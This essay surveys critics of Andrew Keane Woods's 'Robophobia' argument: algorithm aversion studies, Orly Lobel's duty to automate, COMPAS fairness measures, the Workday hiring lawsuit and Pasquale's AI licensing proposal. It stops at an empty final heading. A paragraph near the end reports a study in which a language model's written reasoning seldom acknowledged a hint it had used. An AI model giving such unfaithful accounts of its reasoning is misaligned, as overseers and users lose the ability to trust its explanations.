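# Critics of Andrew Keane Woods's "Robophobia" and the debate over stricter standards for AI

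## What Woods argues and what he concedes

Courts, hospitals, employers and carmakers now let software make or shape decisions that people once made alone, such as whether to release a defendant before trial, what an X-ray shows, or when a car should brake. Lawyers and regulators disagree about how strictly to judge these systems. A common view is that a machine should meet a stricter standard than a human doing the same task: fewer errors, fuller explanations, heavier liability, or official permission before use. Andrew Keane Woods, a law professor then at the University of Arizona and now at LMU Loyola Law School, made one of the fullest arguments against that view. Woods (2022), in *Robophobia*, contended that people, and the laws they write, are biased against nonhuman decision-makers, and that this bias harms people.

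Orly Lobel, another law professor, has made a case similar to Woods's. Frank Pasquale and other scholars of algorithmic accountability hold views that count against his argument, as do people who worry about one error being repeated across many decisions at once. Few of them were responding to Woods, and nobody appears to have published a point-by-point rebuttal.

Woods presented the thesis to general readers in *Our Robophobia* (2020), a February essay for Lawfare, an online magazine on law and national security. The full article followed two years later in the University of Colorado Law Review. By "robot" he means any nonhuman decision-maker, from a driverless car to software on a distant server that produces risk scores. He also criticises his own profession. When he searched law journals for work on algorithmic bias, he got more than 500 results, and only one discussed human bias against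 algorithms. Psychologists had studied the subject for far longer. In the 1950s Paul Meehl argued that statistical tables predict patients' behaviour better than clinicians' intuitions do. Later meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, supported his claim, but doctors mostly went on trusting their intuitions.

### Five types of robophobia

Woods divides the bias into five types. The first is elevated performance standards, where people demand results from machines that nobody demands from people. After one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the governor shut the programme down, but he changed no policy in response to the 1,010 people who died in crashes with human drivers on the state's roads that year. The second is elevated process standards. Critics want an algorithm to give its reasons in full, while human judges regularly issue summary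 orders with no reasons. The third is harsher judgments, where a machine attracts more blame and damages than a person for the same conduct. Woods relies on a survey of judges for this point. The fourth is distrust. A passenger will get into a stranger's car if a ride-hailing app sends it, but hesitates to get into the same car with no driver. The fifth is rules that give priority to human decisions because a human makes them. Woods's example is a set of engineering guidelines that call for a "human in the loop", a person who takes part in the decision or can change it.

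Woods offers this list as description. He allows that there may be good reasons for some of the stricter standards on it, so inclusion on the list is not itself evidence of a mistake. His case for "bias" depends on his argument that the motives people might have (fear of the unknown, opacity, loss of control, worry about jobs, disgust, overconfidence in human ability) explain the stricter standards without justifying them. Opacity, for instance, fails as a justification because human reasoning is often just as hard to inspect.

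Some people have an odder motive. They seem to know that the algorithm is better on average but still choose the human, because they think a human has a better chance of getting a case exactly right. Woods calls this gambling and considers it hardly sensible, but it differs from a false belief about machines.

### The comparative test

Woods's positive argument is that people should judge a machine's errors against those of the person or process it would replace, which he thinks they forget to do. If the machine does better, he argues, society should use it despite its flaws.

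Woods compares people who reject a self-driving car over a single crash to parents who refuse the measles vaccine. These parents look only at the vaccine's risk, and by refusing it they expose their children to the larger risk of measles. The analogy is strongest where someone has measured both risks, as doctors have for measles. Nobody has done so for many automated systems, and Woods accepts in passing that a lack of information about an algorithm's performance can be a reason to hold it to a higher standard.

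Woods argues that a preference for humans is more than a matter of taste because it can harm other people. He imagines a man called Alfred who picks a human doctor for his child because he likes human doctors, drives himself because he overrates his own driving, and ignores his bank's lending algorithm in favour of his intuition. The child, the pedestrians and the bank's stakeholders bear the consequences. Woods would let a patient choose a less accurate human surgeon, since that patient bears most of the risk, but he would not let people drive themselves on public roads once a safer self-driving car exists. He even doubts that litigants should be free to choose human lawyers over a faster and fairer automated process, because the public pays for the slower court.

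Woods's boldest argument is that a fair comparison should include expected progress, because machines improve faster than human drivers. If self-driving cars were 20 percent safer than people, keeping them off the road would clearly cause more deaths. He then supposes a car that is 20 percent worse than human drivers but would soon become many times better "with broad deployment", and argues that banning it would be wrong.

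Suppose human drivers cause 100 deaths a year over a certain mileage, and the new car causes 120 over the same mileage in its first year, then 100, 80 and 60. After three years, each has caused 300 deaths. After four, the car has caused 40 fewer, and the gap grows from there. If the car stops improving at 100 deaths a year, it never makes up for the 20 extra deaths in its first year. Woods recognizes that the result depends on time, and says that one must always ask over what period the machine will improve.

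The argument also depends on the improvement coming from deployment. If engineers could make the same progress with simulators, closed tracks or a small supervised fleet, Woods's own test would require comparing release today with release later. The RAND study that Woods cites in the Lawfare essay estimated that releasing self-driving cars once they are 10 percent better than human drivers, instead of waiting until they are 75 percent better, would save hundreds of thousands of American lives. But those cars are already safer than human drivers when they are released, so the study does not settle whether to release cars that are less safe. If less safe cars are released, the people who die early are also not the people whom the improved cars later save, a problem of distribution to which Woods gives some weight in his concessions.

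### Remedies and concessions

Woods treats robophobia as a judgment error and proposes the usual tools for correcting one. The first is to switch the default. Today a human does the job until somebody makes the case for a machine. Woods suggests reversing this, so that anyone who wanted a human would have to make the case for one. For example, a motor vehicle office could issue licences to robot drivers automatically and make human drivers request non-standard ones, and courts could use bail algorithms unless there was a compelling due process argument against them.

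Design might help as well, because people trust an algorithm more if they have even slight control over it or if it has humanlike traits. Woods mentions a proposal that algorithms should pause before answering, as if thinking. Education would include news reports of a driverless crash that also give the number of crashes human drivers had in the same period.

Woods's most radical remedy is to remove humans from some decisions. He argues that in some settings a person supervising a machine does worse than either would alone, and he writes the ranking as "Robot only > human only > human and robot". His main example of a bad mixture of automation and human control is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people. Woods acknowledges that a ban on half-automated systems would also leave some tasks wholly to people, since the ranking puts humans alone above the mixture. This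 argument is the starting point of his dispute with Pasquale over human oversight.

Woods devotes a part of the article to reasons to be wary of machines, and several objections to his thesis start from points he makes there. He ranks unequal harm as the most important reason. If self-driving cars cut deaths overall but raised them for one group, policymakers might reasonably decide that the unequal distribution cancels the benefit. He writes that the decision is not "a kind of tally of the benefits minus the costs." This qualifies his thesis considerably, because a machine can do better than humans overall and still be the wrong choice.

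He also grants that it is reasonable to refuse a machine that improves welfare in the short term if dependence on it would strengthen an already dominant company. Wide use of the machine might give its owner "too much power with too little accountability", even if every user benefited equally. He also acknowledges automation bias, the tendency to trust an output too much because a machine produced it, and writes that "pro-robot bias is no better than antirobot bias."

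Woods addresses harm at scale most directly in an earlier passage on criminal justice, where he says that "one bad algorithm multiplied over millions of decisions" will do more damage than a single bad human decision-maker. From this he infers only that officials must assess the risks carefully before using such a system. He also makes a concession that tends to go unnoticed. An algorithm forces its designers to state what they want to maximise, and Woods thinks that "an algorithm is the wrong choice" if a government cannot or will not say. He concludes that none of these reasons justifies the general hostility he sees toward machines.

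### Are people biased against machines?

The argument so far assumes that the hostility exists. Much of the evidence available to Woods in 2022 concerned algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is more accurate than a person's, especially after seeing the algorithm err. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey popularized the term with experiments they published in 2015. They asked people to bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, for example about how well business students would do. Participants who had first watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen it err, were less willing to bet on it, even though it had been more accurate than the human.

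Woods reports that people who saw an algorithm err "would immediately and almost completely lose faith" in it. The original study found only that they became less likely to bet on the model. He also notes that people were willing to trust the algorithm until they saw it fail, which looks more like an overreaction to visible error than a standing prejudice. In a 2018 follow-up, the same three researchers found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify it even slightly.

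The survey of judges was still a conference poster when Woods cited it. In the published version, *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022) gave 967 trial judges a short written case in which a taxi hits a pedestrian after glare from a mirrored building fools its human driver or, if the taxi is self-driving, its sensors. The judges who read about the self-driving taxi also read that such cars have accident rates similar to those of human drivers.

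In the first experiment, the pedestrian was jaywalking and glancing at her phone, and 531 judges had to divide the fault. On average, they assigned 52 percent of it to the taxi when it was self-driving and 43 percent when a human was driving. In the second, the taxi company had accepted full liability, and 436 judges decided only how much to award for pain and suffering. The mean award was $330,000 against the self-driving taxi and $256,000 against the human-driven one, but the median was $100,000 in both groups. Part of the difference in means came from judges who awarded nothing, who made up 13 percent of the human-driver group and 6 percent of the self-driving group.

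Rachlinski and Wistrich read this as bias, but they say the machine's higher share of fault could be sensible. A human driver can hit someone after a moment's inattention, while a self-driving car's failure may result from poor testing by its engineers. The damages are harder to justify this way because the injury was the same. Some judges read a version that named the human driver. They assigned 39 percent of the fault to "Brad", 43 percent to "DeShawn" and 47 percent to "Bonnie". Bonnie's figure was statistically indistinguishable from the machine's, so the judges seem to have treated a woman driver about as harshly as the self-driving taxi.

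Both studies are now old, and enough research has followed to pool the results. In *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), Xin Qin and colleagues combined 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They measured preference with Cohen's d, the gap between two averages in standard deviations; by convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. People preferred AI (d = 0.27) when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for a personal approach. If either condition was not met, they preferred humans (d = −0.50).

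That second figure reflects good sense rather than bias where people correctly think the machine is less capable. Woods's description fits only cases in which the machine is better and people still avoid it. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives the example of skin cancer, which AI diagnoses at least as well as people do, yet patients are reluctant to rely on AI because they want personal treatment. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) similarly distinguish preferring humans to algorithms that generally outperform them from a "softer" preference for humans in the abstract, without clear evidence about which performs better. Only the first is clearly an error, and researchers mostly cannot distinguish the two using surveys of attitudes.

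The general claim has also become weaker over time. In *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela pooled 440 effect sizes from two decades of experiments on consumers and found a small average aversion to AI (d = −0.21). The aversion approached zero in the most recent years and was smaller in more realistic experiments. Responses were most negative towards robots with bodies, and were worse in transport and public safety than in business. Woods's description is therefore best supported in cases such as driverless cars, his leading example.

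Experimental findings differ. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, asked people to evaluate answers to economic questions and found that they did not systematically favour the human ones. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, participants took longer to accept advice from an algorithm than from a human but agreed with it as often. By contrast, the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis that found a strong "human superiority effect" when people had to decide whether to follow advice, rather than only judge it as bystanders.

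The opposite error, trusting machines too much, has become easier to find. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), automation bias persists with new AI tools, and its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether users are accountable for the result. Two recent studies of physicians measured both errors in the same people. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians raised their accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 percent with help from a language model. When they had been wrong and the model was right, they took its advice 64.3 percent of the time. When they had been right and the model was wrong, they resisted its advice 64.6 percent of the time. They therefore rejected good advice and accepted bad advice at almost the same rate, a little over a third.

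The balance was much less even in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), which tested a tool-using system built on OpenAI's o3 reasoning model. Over-reliance on wrong outputs was 23.9 percent (49 cases), and aversion to correct ones was 4.6 percent (5 cases).

This evidence supports "inconsistent trust" better than a bias in one direction. Woods partly acknowledges this in the Lawfare essay, where he wrote that people defer to robots uncritically in some areas and avoid them in others, and denied wanting more technology overall. But the term "robophobia" and some of his remedies address only too little trust. A default in favour of machines would help with that but make excessive trust worse. His design proposals face the same difficulty. In the study of 46 physicians, adding a supporting citation to the model's advice made the physicians more trusting but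 no better at telling good advice from bad. Their uptake of correct advice rose from 34 to 77 percent, while their resistance to incorrect advice fell from 92 to 35 percent.

The comparative test still holds, because a regulator can ask whether a machine beats the human alternative even if the public has no bias. But these points do weaken the inference that a rule is a symptom of bias because it is stricter on machines.

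### Woods's later position

In *Who Decides What AI Decides*, a profile for Loyola, Krieger reports that Woods calls himself a "techno-realist". Woods wants medicine, transport and legal services to adopt AI faster, but he has not become a general advocate for the technology industry. He wants democratic governments, not a few companies, to set the rules for digital platforms. In Krieger's words, self-driving cars, medical AI, legal document search and autonomous weapons are "objectively proven safer and more reliable than humans." Woods is more careful in his own article, where he writes of what autonomous weapons "promise" and admits that nobody had the data to compare all self-driving cars with all human drivers.

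Woods is writing a book on when the state should set rules in place of the market, and when machines should decide in place of humans. His forthcoming article, "A Deference Regime for Machines", takes up the second question in the courts. Krieger gives the example of Arkansas, where a state welfare agency replaced its caseworkers with an algorithm. Many people had their health care benefits cut, and they sued. Woods suggests that judges dealing with algorithms can draw on doctrines from administrative, corporate and contract law, which they already use to decide how far to defer to another decision-maker. Courts defer to an agency partly because of its expertise, and to a contract because the parties agreed to it. The people in Arkansas had not agreed to the algorithm, so the case for deferring to it would have to rest on how well it decided.

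## Orly Lobel's allied case and the objection from bias

Orly Lobel, who teaches at the University of San Diego, applies the comparative test to discrimination, the subject that critics of algorithms discuss most. In her book *The Equality Machine* (2022), she argues that people can build AI to detect and reduce discrimination.

Roberts, in *The Health Equity Machine?*, recounts one of the book's examples. The US Food and Drug Administration's database on medical devices does not list patients' gender, so computer scientists wrote an algorithm to look for gendered pronouns in the incident reports. Of 340,000 reports of injury or death, 67 percent involved women. Vido (2023) describes another example in *Digital dreams*, a review for the Australian magazine Inside Story. Researchers used AI to analyse decades of US Supreme Court transcripts and showed how often people interrupted the female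 justices. The court changed its rules on the order of questions. In both examples the software measures a disparity and leaves the decisions to people. Lobel's legal proposals also cover software that makes the decisions itself, and that use is harder to defend.

### From a double standard to a duty to automate

In *The Law of AI for Good* (2023), Lobel lists six fallacies in debates about technology policy. The first, which she considers the most significant, is a double standard that demands perfection from AI instead of asking whether it does better than people. The others are treating AI as fixed when it improves, ignoring the scarcity of human experts, giving the risks of using a tool more weight than the risks of going without it, seeing no option between adopting a tool and banning it, and making false assumptions about distribution. Her point about scarcity refines Woods's comparative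 test. News reports may compare a radiology algorithm with two highly trained radiologists reading the same scan, but few patients would ever have two experts read their scans.

Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, sets out six axes on which to compare a machine with a human:

- current performance, including accuracy, consistency, safety and speed
- scalability and access
- opacity and explainability
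- how easily people can trace and detect failures
- prospects for learning and improvement
- liability schemes

Lobel wants the law to recognise a right to demand AI, and a duty to deploy it, where it outperforms people. She points out that the EU's data protection law gives people a right to avoid some fully automated decisions, while no equivalent law requires automation. Her precedent is aviation, where planes may fly with only a thousand feet of vertical separation if they use autopilot and their instruments are accurate enough.

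Lobel's duty to deploy goes further than Woods's switch of the default, since it could make it unlawful for an agency to keep using people once a better system exists. Lobel also wants a right to "complete and connected datasets", because nobody can check an algorithm for bias against a group that is missing from the data. She accepts that this right can conflict with privacy. She would also make it a legal requirement to use AI-based software to tackle gender and racial pay gaps.

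In other respects she is more balanced than Woods. She wants policy to correct both "algorithmic adoration" and algorithm aversion, so her remedies are less open to the complaint that they address too little trust in AI but not too much. She also denies that optimism about AI means less government. In *Reply to the Dream Team*, she calls for laws that would give the public much more access to data and AI.

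A legal duty needs a clear rule for when it applies, however, and Lobel does not say how to weigh her six axes against one another. A system could be more accurate than the officials it replaces but harder to correct, and her essay does not settle whether an agency would then have to adopt it. The same problem arises when a system harms people unequally, which is Woods's main reservation, because Lobel treats equality mainly as a reason to automate.

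### How algorithms learn to discriminate

Critics object that an algorithm trained on past decisions will learn the prejudices in those decisions and apply them to everyone it assesses. Their standard example is a recruiting tool that Amazon began building in 2014. Reuters reported in 2018 that engineers had trained it on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and Amazon eventually abandoned the tool.

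Lobel complains that people who retell the story of Amazon's recruiting tool leave out that Amazon tested it for bias and never deployed it. That is close to Amazon's own account, but Reuters's sources said recruiters had looked at the tool's recommendations, though they did not rely on them alone. The episode shows that engineers can find a bias and stop a project over it. It also shows that a fix can fail, because Amazon edited the tool to ignore the offending terms but could not be sure it would not discriminate in other ways.

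Lemley, in *Discrimination and the Human Algorithm*, gives the reply that Woods's argument also suggests. An algorithm that discriminates is usually reflecting discrimination by people, and the people hide it better. A judge who gives men longer sentences than women does not mention gender in the explanation, while AIs "have to show their work". Lemley suspects that much of the backlash comes from the visibility of machine bias and not from a worse record. (He illustrates this with a tool that favoured applicants named Jared who played lacrosse. He attributes it to Amazon, but the story comes from a lawyer's account of a different product.)

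Roberts's examples show that some of the harm comes from designers' choices about what to predict or how to use the prediction, rather than from copying a prejudiced decision-maker. One health algorithm used the cost of patients' past care as a stand-in for their need. People who cannot afford care cost less, so the algorithm underestimated their need, and Roberts cites a study in which such a system missed over half of the Black patients who could have benefited from more care. Another system double-booked appointments when it predicted that a patient would not turn up. Its predictions could be correct and still leave patients of colour with worse service, because obstacles outside their control made them miss more appointments.

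### COMPAS and the meaning of "fair"

The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016, reporters at ProPublica compared its scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9 percent of Black defendants and 23.5 percent of white defendants as higher risk. Northpointe, the company that sold the tool, replied that roughly six in ten people with a high score went on to reoffend, whether they were Black or white.

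Both calculations can be right at once, as an invented example shows. Each group has 100 people, but more of group A reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| People the tool flags | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 40 | 16 |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 80% |
| Harmless people flagged | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

The tool is fair by Northpointe's standard because 80 percent of flags are correct in each group, but it is unfair by ProPublica's because a harmless person in group A is four times as likely to be flagged as one in the other group.

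The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova set out the formula behind this conflict in 2017. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *s* the share of reoffenders the tool flags, and *v* the share of flagged people who reoffend. The share of non-reoffenders flagged is then *s* × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *p*/(1 − *p*). In the example, *s* and *v* are 0.8 in both groups and only *p* differs, so the formula gives 0.8 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.20 for A and 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.05 for B.

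An official could insist on flagging 20 percent of harmless people in group B as well, or 16 people. Even if the tool then caught all 20 reoffenders, only 20 of its 36 flags (56 percent) would be right, so flags would no longer be equally accurate in the two groups. No method can equalise all of these measures unless prediction is perfect or the groups reoffend at the same rate.

That includes human judgment, so the conflict is not unique to machines. It still complicates the comparative test, because nobody can say whether a tool is fairer than a judge without first choosing a measure of fairness. The data are also a problem, because researchers usually count someone as reoffending when police arrest or charge them again. If police watch one group more closely, its reoffending rate will look higher than it is, and neither ProPublica's measure nor Northpointe's would reveal this distortion.

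Lobel acknowledges the debate over COMPAS but writes that the evidence "demonstrates" that a shift to such tools reduces overall racial bias. The evidence is more mixed. In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that people recruited online, with no expertise in criminal justice, predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, at roughly 65 percent. Lobel answers that early experiments of this kind artificially improved participants' results by telling them how accurate they were as they went along. Judges rarely get such prompt feedback. This is a fair criticism of the human benchmark, but it concerns accuracy and does not show that COMPAS is less biased.

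A 2017 working paper on bail by Jon Kleinberg and four co-authors offers better support. They trained an algorithm on records of people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013, and simulated what would have happened if it had decided whom to release before trial. If the algorithm had detained people at the same rate as the judges, it would have cut failures to appear in court by up to 24.7 percent. It could instead have detained up to 41.9 percent fewer people with no increase in failures to appear. It kept almost all of the gain when the researchers barred it from detaining a larger share of Black and Hispanic defendants than the judges had.

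The researchers had to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if judges had released them. Because some judges release more people than others, they could compare the algorithm's choices with those of stricter judges. The result is a simulation of one purpose-built algorithm in one city, more than a decade ago. It shows that a tool can improve on judges without widening racial disparities, but it doesn't show that the tools courts buy do so.

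### What Lobel's readers pressed against her

In March 2023, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog published a symposium on Lobel's book. The contributors discussed her, not Woods, and most were sympathetic. Their doubts concern the work an "equality machine" would require.

Lemley's point that AI shows its work matters only if somebody checks that work. Gillis, in *The Transparency Machine*, agrees that algorithms can make the basis of a decision clearer, but doubts that institutions will take advantage of this. US non-mortgage lenders, for instance, face limits on collecting the demographic data they would need to monitor unequal effects. Bornstein, in *The Machine in the Mirror*, warns that tools which match applicants to a firm's successful employees may magnify bias. She prefers tools that test for the qualities an employer wants, with regular audits. Roberts worries that without targeted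 interventions "the reality will fall regrettably short", and she proposes letting developers sell a product that works for one population, provided they collect data on other populations by a deadline.

Chien and Vido object to Lobel's goal as well as her means. Chien argues in *In Praise of Inequality* that equal treatment by an algorithm will not close an existing gap, and that inclusive AI tools may stop things getting worse but are not enough to make them better. Vido argues that Lobel neglects the political causes of inequality. His example is workplace software for reporting misconduct, which appears to leave the sensitive data with the employer at a time when American workers have lost much of their capacity to organise. Such software could treat every complaint consistently and still strengthen the employer's position.

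Lobel replied to the symposium, though not to Vido. She accepts that relying on technology can breed complacency, a worry two other contributors had raised, but thinks inaction is as dangerous as imperfect action. If ethical critics stay out of the industry, she argues, the few people who already shape the technology will have even more influence. On economic inequality, she says she deliberately left some choices open because societies can reasonably disagree about them. Her reply answers the charge of naivety better than it answers Vido's point about control, although her call for wider access to data would partly address that point.

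### Hiring tools and *Mobley v. Workday*

Recent audits of hiring tools have found bias, but not always in the direction the Amazon story suggests. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), Jiafu An and colleagues had five models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. The models gave higher scores to women and lower scores to Black men than to otherwise similar candidates. These differences could change the chance of being hired by one to three percentage points. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) tested models with realistic details such as company descriptions and found that interview rates favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percent. Newer models have replaced those in both studies, and an employer's own system may behave differently.

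The main court case is *Mobley v. Workday*, against a company whose hiring software many employers use. HR Dive reports that Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through it and received only rejections, some in the middle of the night. He and his co-plaintiffs allege discrimination by race, age, sex and disability. *AI Weeds Out Older and Minority Job Applicants, Lawsuit Against Workday Claims* (Marbella, 2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let claims of disparate impact proceed. Disparate impact means that a practice disadvantages a protected group, even if nobody intended it. The theory suits cases about algorithms, which have no intentions, because plaintiffs don't have to prove intent. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using it to enforce civil rights law, but private plaintiffs such as Mobley can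 still use it.

In June 2026 Lin allowed claims under California law to proceed. Workday had argued that its liability must depend on its customers' liability, but she held that a company can be directly liable for its own part in hiring (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). On November 10, Workday opposed the plaintiffs' request for a class action and asked her to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim. It called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). The hearing is set for March 9, 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

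Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, as Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. The rule only stops employers from using a machine to escape a duty that would apply to a human recruiter, so it is not a stricter standard in Woods's sense.

To judge whether the software is more biased than the recruiters it assists, a court or an employer needs to compare the audits with a human benchmark. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to large American employers, and applicants with distinctively Black names were 2.1 percentage points less likely to hear back. An and colleagues estimated gaps of about the same size, though their experiment simulated hiring rather than measuring replies. On this evidence, AI can be about as biased as people, less biased, or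 biased against different groups, so neither side can claim a general advantage.

A direct comparison would need the records of real applicants, and the Workday case shows how hard these are to obtain. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias-testing data, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. She also declined to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data because the plaintiffs had not shown that Workday controlled it, although some customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday.

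## Frank Pasquale and the objection from opacity and missing accountability

A regulator needs evidence of how a machine decides in order to judge it by its results, and the people it harms need someone to hold accountable. The Workday plaintiffs have struggled to get that evidence. Frank Pasquale, a law professor at Cornell, has written about both needs since *The Black Box Society* (2015), his book on secret scoring in finance and internet search. Woods cites that book among the works that warn about algorithms. Pasquale does not appear to have answered Woods by name. His *New Laws of Robotics* came out in October 2020, before the final version of Woods's article, and his main later article on the subject does not cite Woods.

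### Four laws and the reason behind them

The title refers to the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose three laws told robots not to harm people. Pasquale, in *The New Laws of Robotics*, an excerpt from the book, addresses four laws to the people who build robots:

1. AI should complement professionals and not replace them.
2. It should not counterfeit humanity.
3. It should not intensify zero-sum arms races.
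4. It must always indicate who created, controls and owns it.

The first law rests on a view of what professionals do. In *Professional Judgment in an Era of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, Pasquale objects to breaking professions into jobs, jobs into tasks, and tasks into observation, information processing and action. This approach works for cooling a server farm, where everyone agrees on the goal, but less well for treating a patient with a slight ache, who might take a drug, try physical therapy or learn to live with it. Doctors, insurers and patients can reasonably disagree about which outcome is best, so nobody can tell an algorithm what to optimise. Woods concedes that an algorithm is the wrong choice for a government that cannot state its aims. Pasquale's argument implies that the aims of much of medicine and teaching cannot be stated either.

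Professional judgment also includes answering for a decision. Pasquale (2019) argues in *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines* that legal reasons must come from "a responsible person". He imagines a red-light camera that fines a motorist and takes the money from her bank account, with no appeal. No official's bias would affect the fine, but somebody would still have written the rules, and she could not confront that person. On this view, a machine with the same error rate as a human is not an equal substitute if only the human has to explain a decision and face the consequences.

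Pasquale would let a chatbot issue fishing licences, and he accepts rapid automation in transport and manufacturing, provided displaced workers get fair pay and a route to other work. He therefore disagrees with Woods less about driverless cars, Woods's leading example, than about judges, doctors, teachers and caseworkers. They also disagree about design, because Woods's proposal for humanlike algorithms is hard to reconcile with Pasquale's second law.

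Pasquale observes that the worse people do a job now, the better a robot looks beside them, which bears directly on the comparative test. Many Americans deal with the law through confusing forms and overworked officials, so an app easily improves on what they have. Lobel treats the scarcity of good human service as a reason to automate. But comparing an app with a neglected service leaves out the option of repairing the service, although Lobel's comparison is the realistic one where a legislature will not pay for repairs.

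The four laws are vague about enforcement. In *Humanizing Automation*, an admiring review in Issues in Science and Technology, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman asks which agencies would act against technology companies, and with what deadlines and penalties.

### Unlawful until justified

Pasquale gives a more concrete answer in *From Transparency to Justification* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2022), written with Gianclaudio Malgieri, a data protection scholar at Leiden University. They propose "unlawfulness by default". Regulators now tend to presume that a firm's AI is legal until they suspect wrongdoing. Under the proposal, the firm would first have to show that its system was secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable.

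In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, Malgieri and Pasquale (2023) developed this into a licensing scheme. Their definition of "high-risk" comes from the draft EU AI Act and covers uses such as hiring, policing, medical devices and cars. A developer would submit a justification to a public authority, and the public could read it in full or in summary. The authority could start with the largest companies, perhaps those whose systems affect more than a million people. Fees could pay for its work. Audits and renewals would help it catch firms that later broke their promises.

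A licence would depend on the use. Researchers found that people who searched Bing for Parkinson's disease tended to have tiny tremors in their mouse movements, which only machine learning could detect. A health provider could get a licence to use that pattern for early diagnosis, but a company that wanted to use it to discriminate against people likely to fall ill could not.

Malgieri and Pasquale prefer permission in advance partly because a late ban can itself do harm. They say that users of Replika, a companion chatbot, suffered emotional distress after Italy's data protection authority blocked it in 2023. They also doubt that a machine's measured advantage will last, citing among other examples a study in which ChatGPT became much worse at identifying prime numbers within months. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that the study had tested only primes,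 so the apparent decline mostly reflected a switch from answering "prime" to answering "not prime". Models do change after a test, but that is as much a reason to repeat the comparison as to require a licence.

Lobel attacks "unlawfulness by default" in *Automation Rights*, which is the closest the two camps come to a direct exchange. Her general complaint about one-sided attention to AI's risks is persuasive here, because none of the five requirements takes into account how well the existing human process performs. A hospital could be stuck with a less accurate method while a better tool waited for its licence. But Lobel omits that the 2022 abstract puts the burden of proof only on "some AI developers". The 2023 article is less consistent, since it focuses on high-risk systems but at one point would extend the duty to any AI system.

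A licensing authority could adopt the comparative test as its measure of accuracy, much as drug regulators compare a new drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. The two sides would still disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. Under Woods's switched default, anyone who wanted a human would have to justify using one, while Malgieri and Pasquale would make the developer justify using the machine. The burden matters most when there is little evidence, because whoever bears it then loses. Developers usually hold the test results, which is a good reason to make them produce the evidence.

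### Opacity and the human alternative

A system can be opaque because its owner keeps it secret or because nobody can follow how it works. *State v. Loomis*, the leading American case, was about secrecy. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two lesser charges after Wisconsin prosecutors linked him to a drive-by shooting. The judge mentioned his high COMPAS risk scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores because the company that made COMPAS treated its method of weighing the factors as a trade secret.

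The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence in 2016. It reasoned that he could check the answers and public records that went into the scores, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. Judges could go on using COMPAS as long as the score was not "determinative" and came with a written warning that mentioned the secrecy of its method. The court thus accepted a score whose workings neither Loomis nor the judge could examine, although Woods presents the case as an example of judicial scepticism towards algorithms.

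Woods agrees that a secret tool in criminal justice is worrying, but not because it is a machine. He relies on the law professor Aziz Huq to address systems that are hard to understand even when their workings are public. Huq concluded that nobody can assume in advance that machine decisions are more opaque than human ones.

The usual rejoinder is that a person can be questioned and punished. A lawyer can cross-examine a caseworker, an appeals court can send a decision back for better reasons, and an agency can discipline an official who lied. The point is weaker for judges, whom American law protects from damages claims over their rulings, and for jurors, who need not explain a verdict. Lawyers can also question a developer, and an expert with access to the software can change one fact and run the case again, which nobody can do with a judge. The rejoinder shows that somebody must answer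 for a decision, but that person need not be the one who made it.

Philosophers have debated the same double standard. John Zerilli and three colleagues argued in 2019 that people explain one another's conduct by citing beliefs and reasons, without describing what happened in the brain, and that it is unfair to demand much more of algorithms. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied that some situations, such as automated driving, call for greater transparency from algorithms. If a driver misses a stop sign, it is usually enough to learn that she was looking elsewhere, but if a self-driving car misses one, engineers need to know what in the image caused the error so that they can fix the software.

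Language models can now give reasons in ordinary words, but these may not be the real ones. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answers to test questions. When the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25 percent of the time. This result does not show that humans are more transparent, because newer models have replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet and people also misreport their own reasons. But it does mean that a fluent explanation is not enough to make a decision accountable.

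### When nobody has to answer

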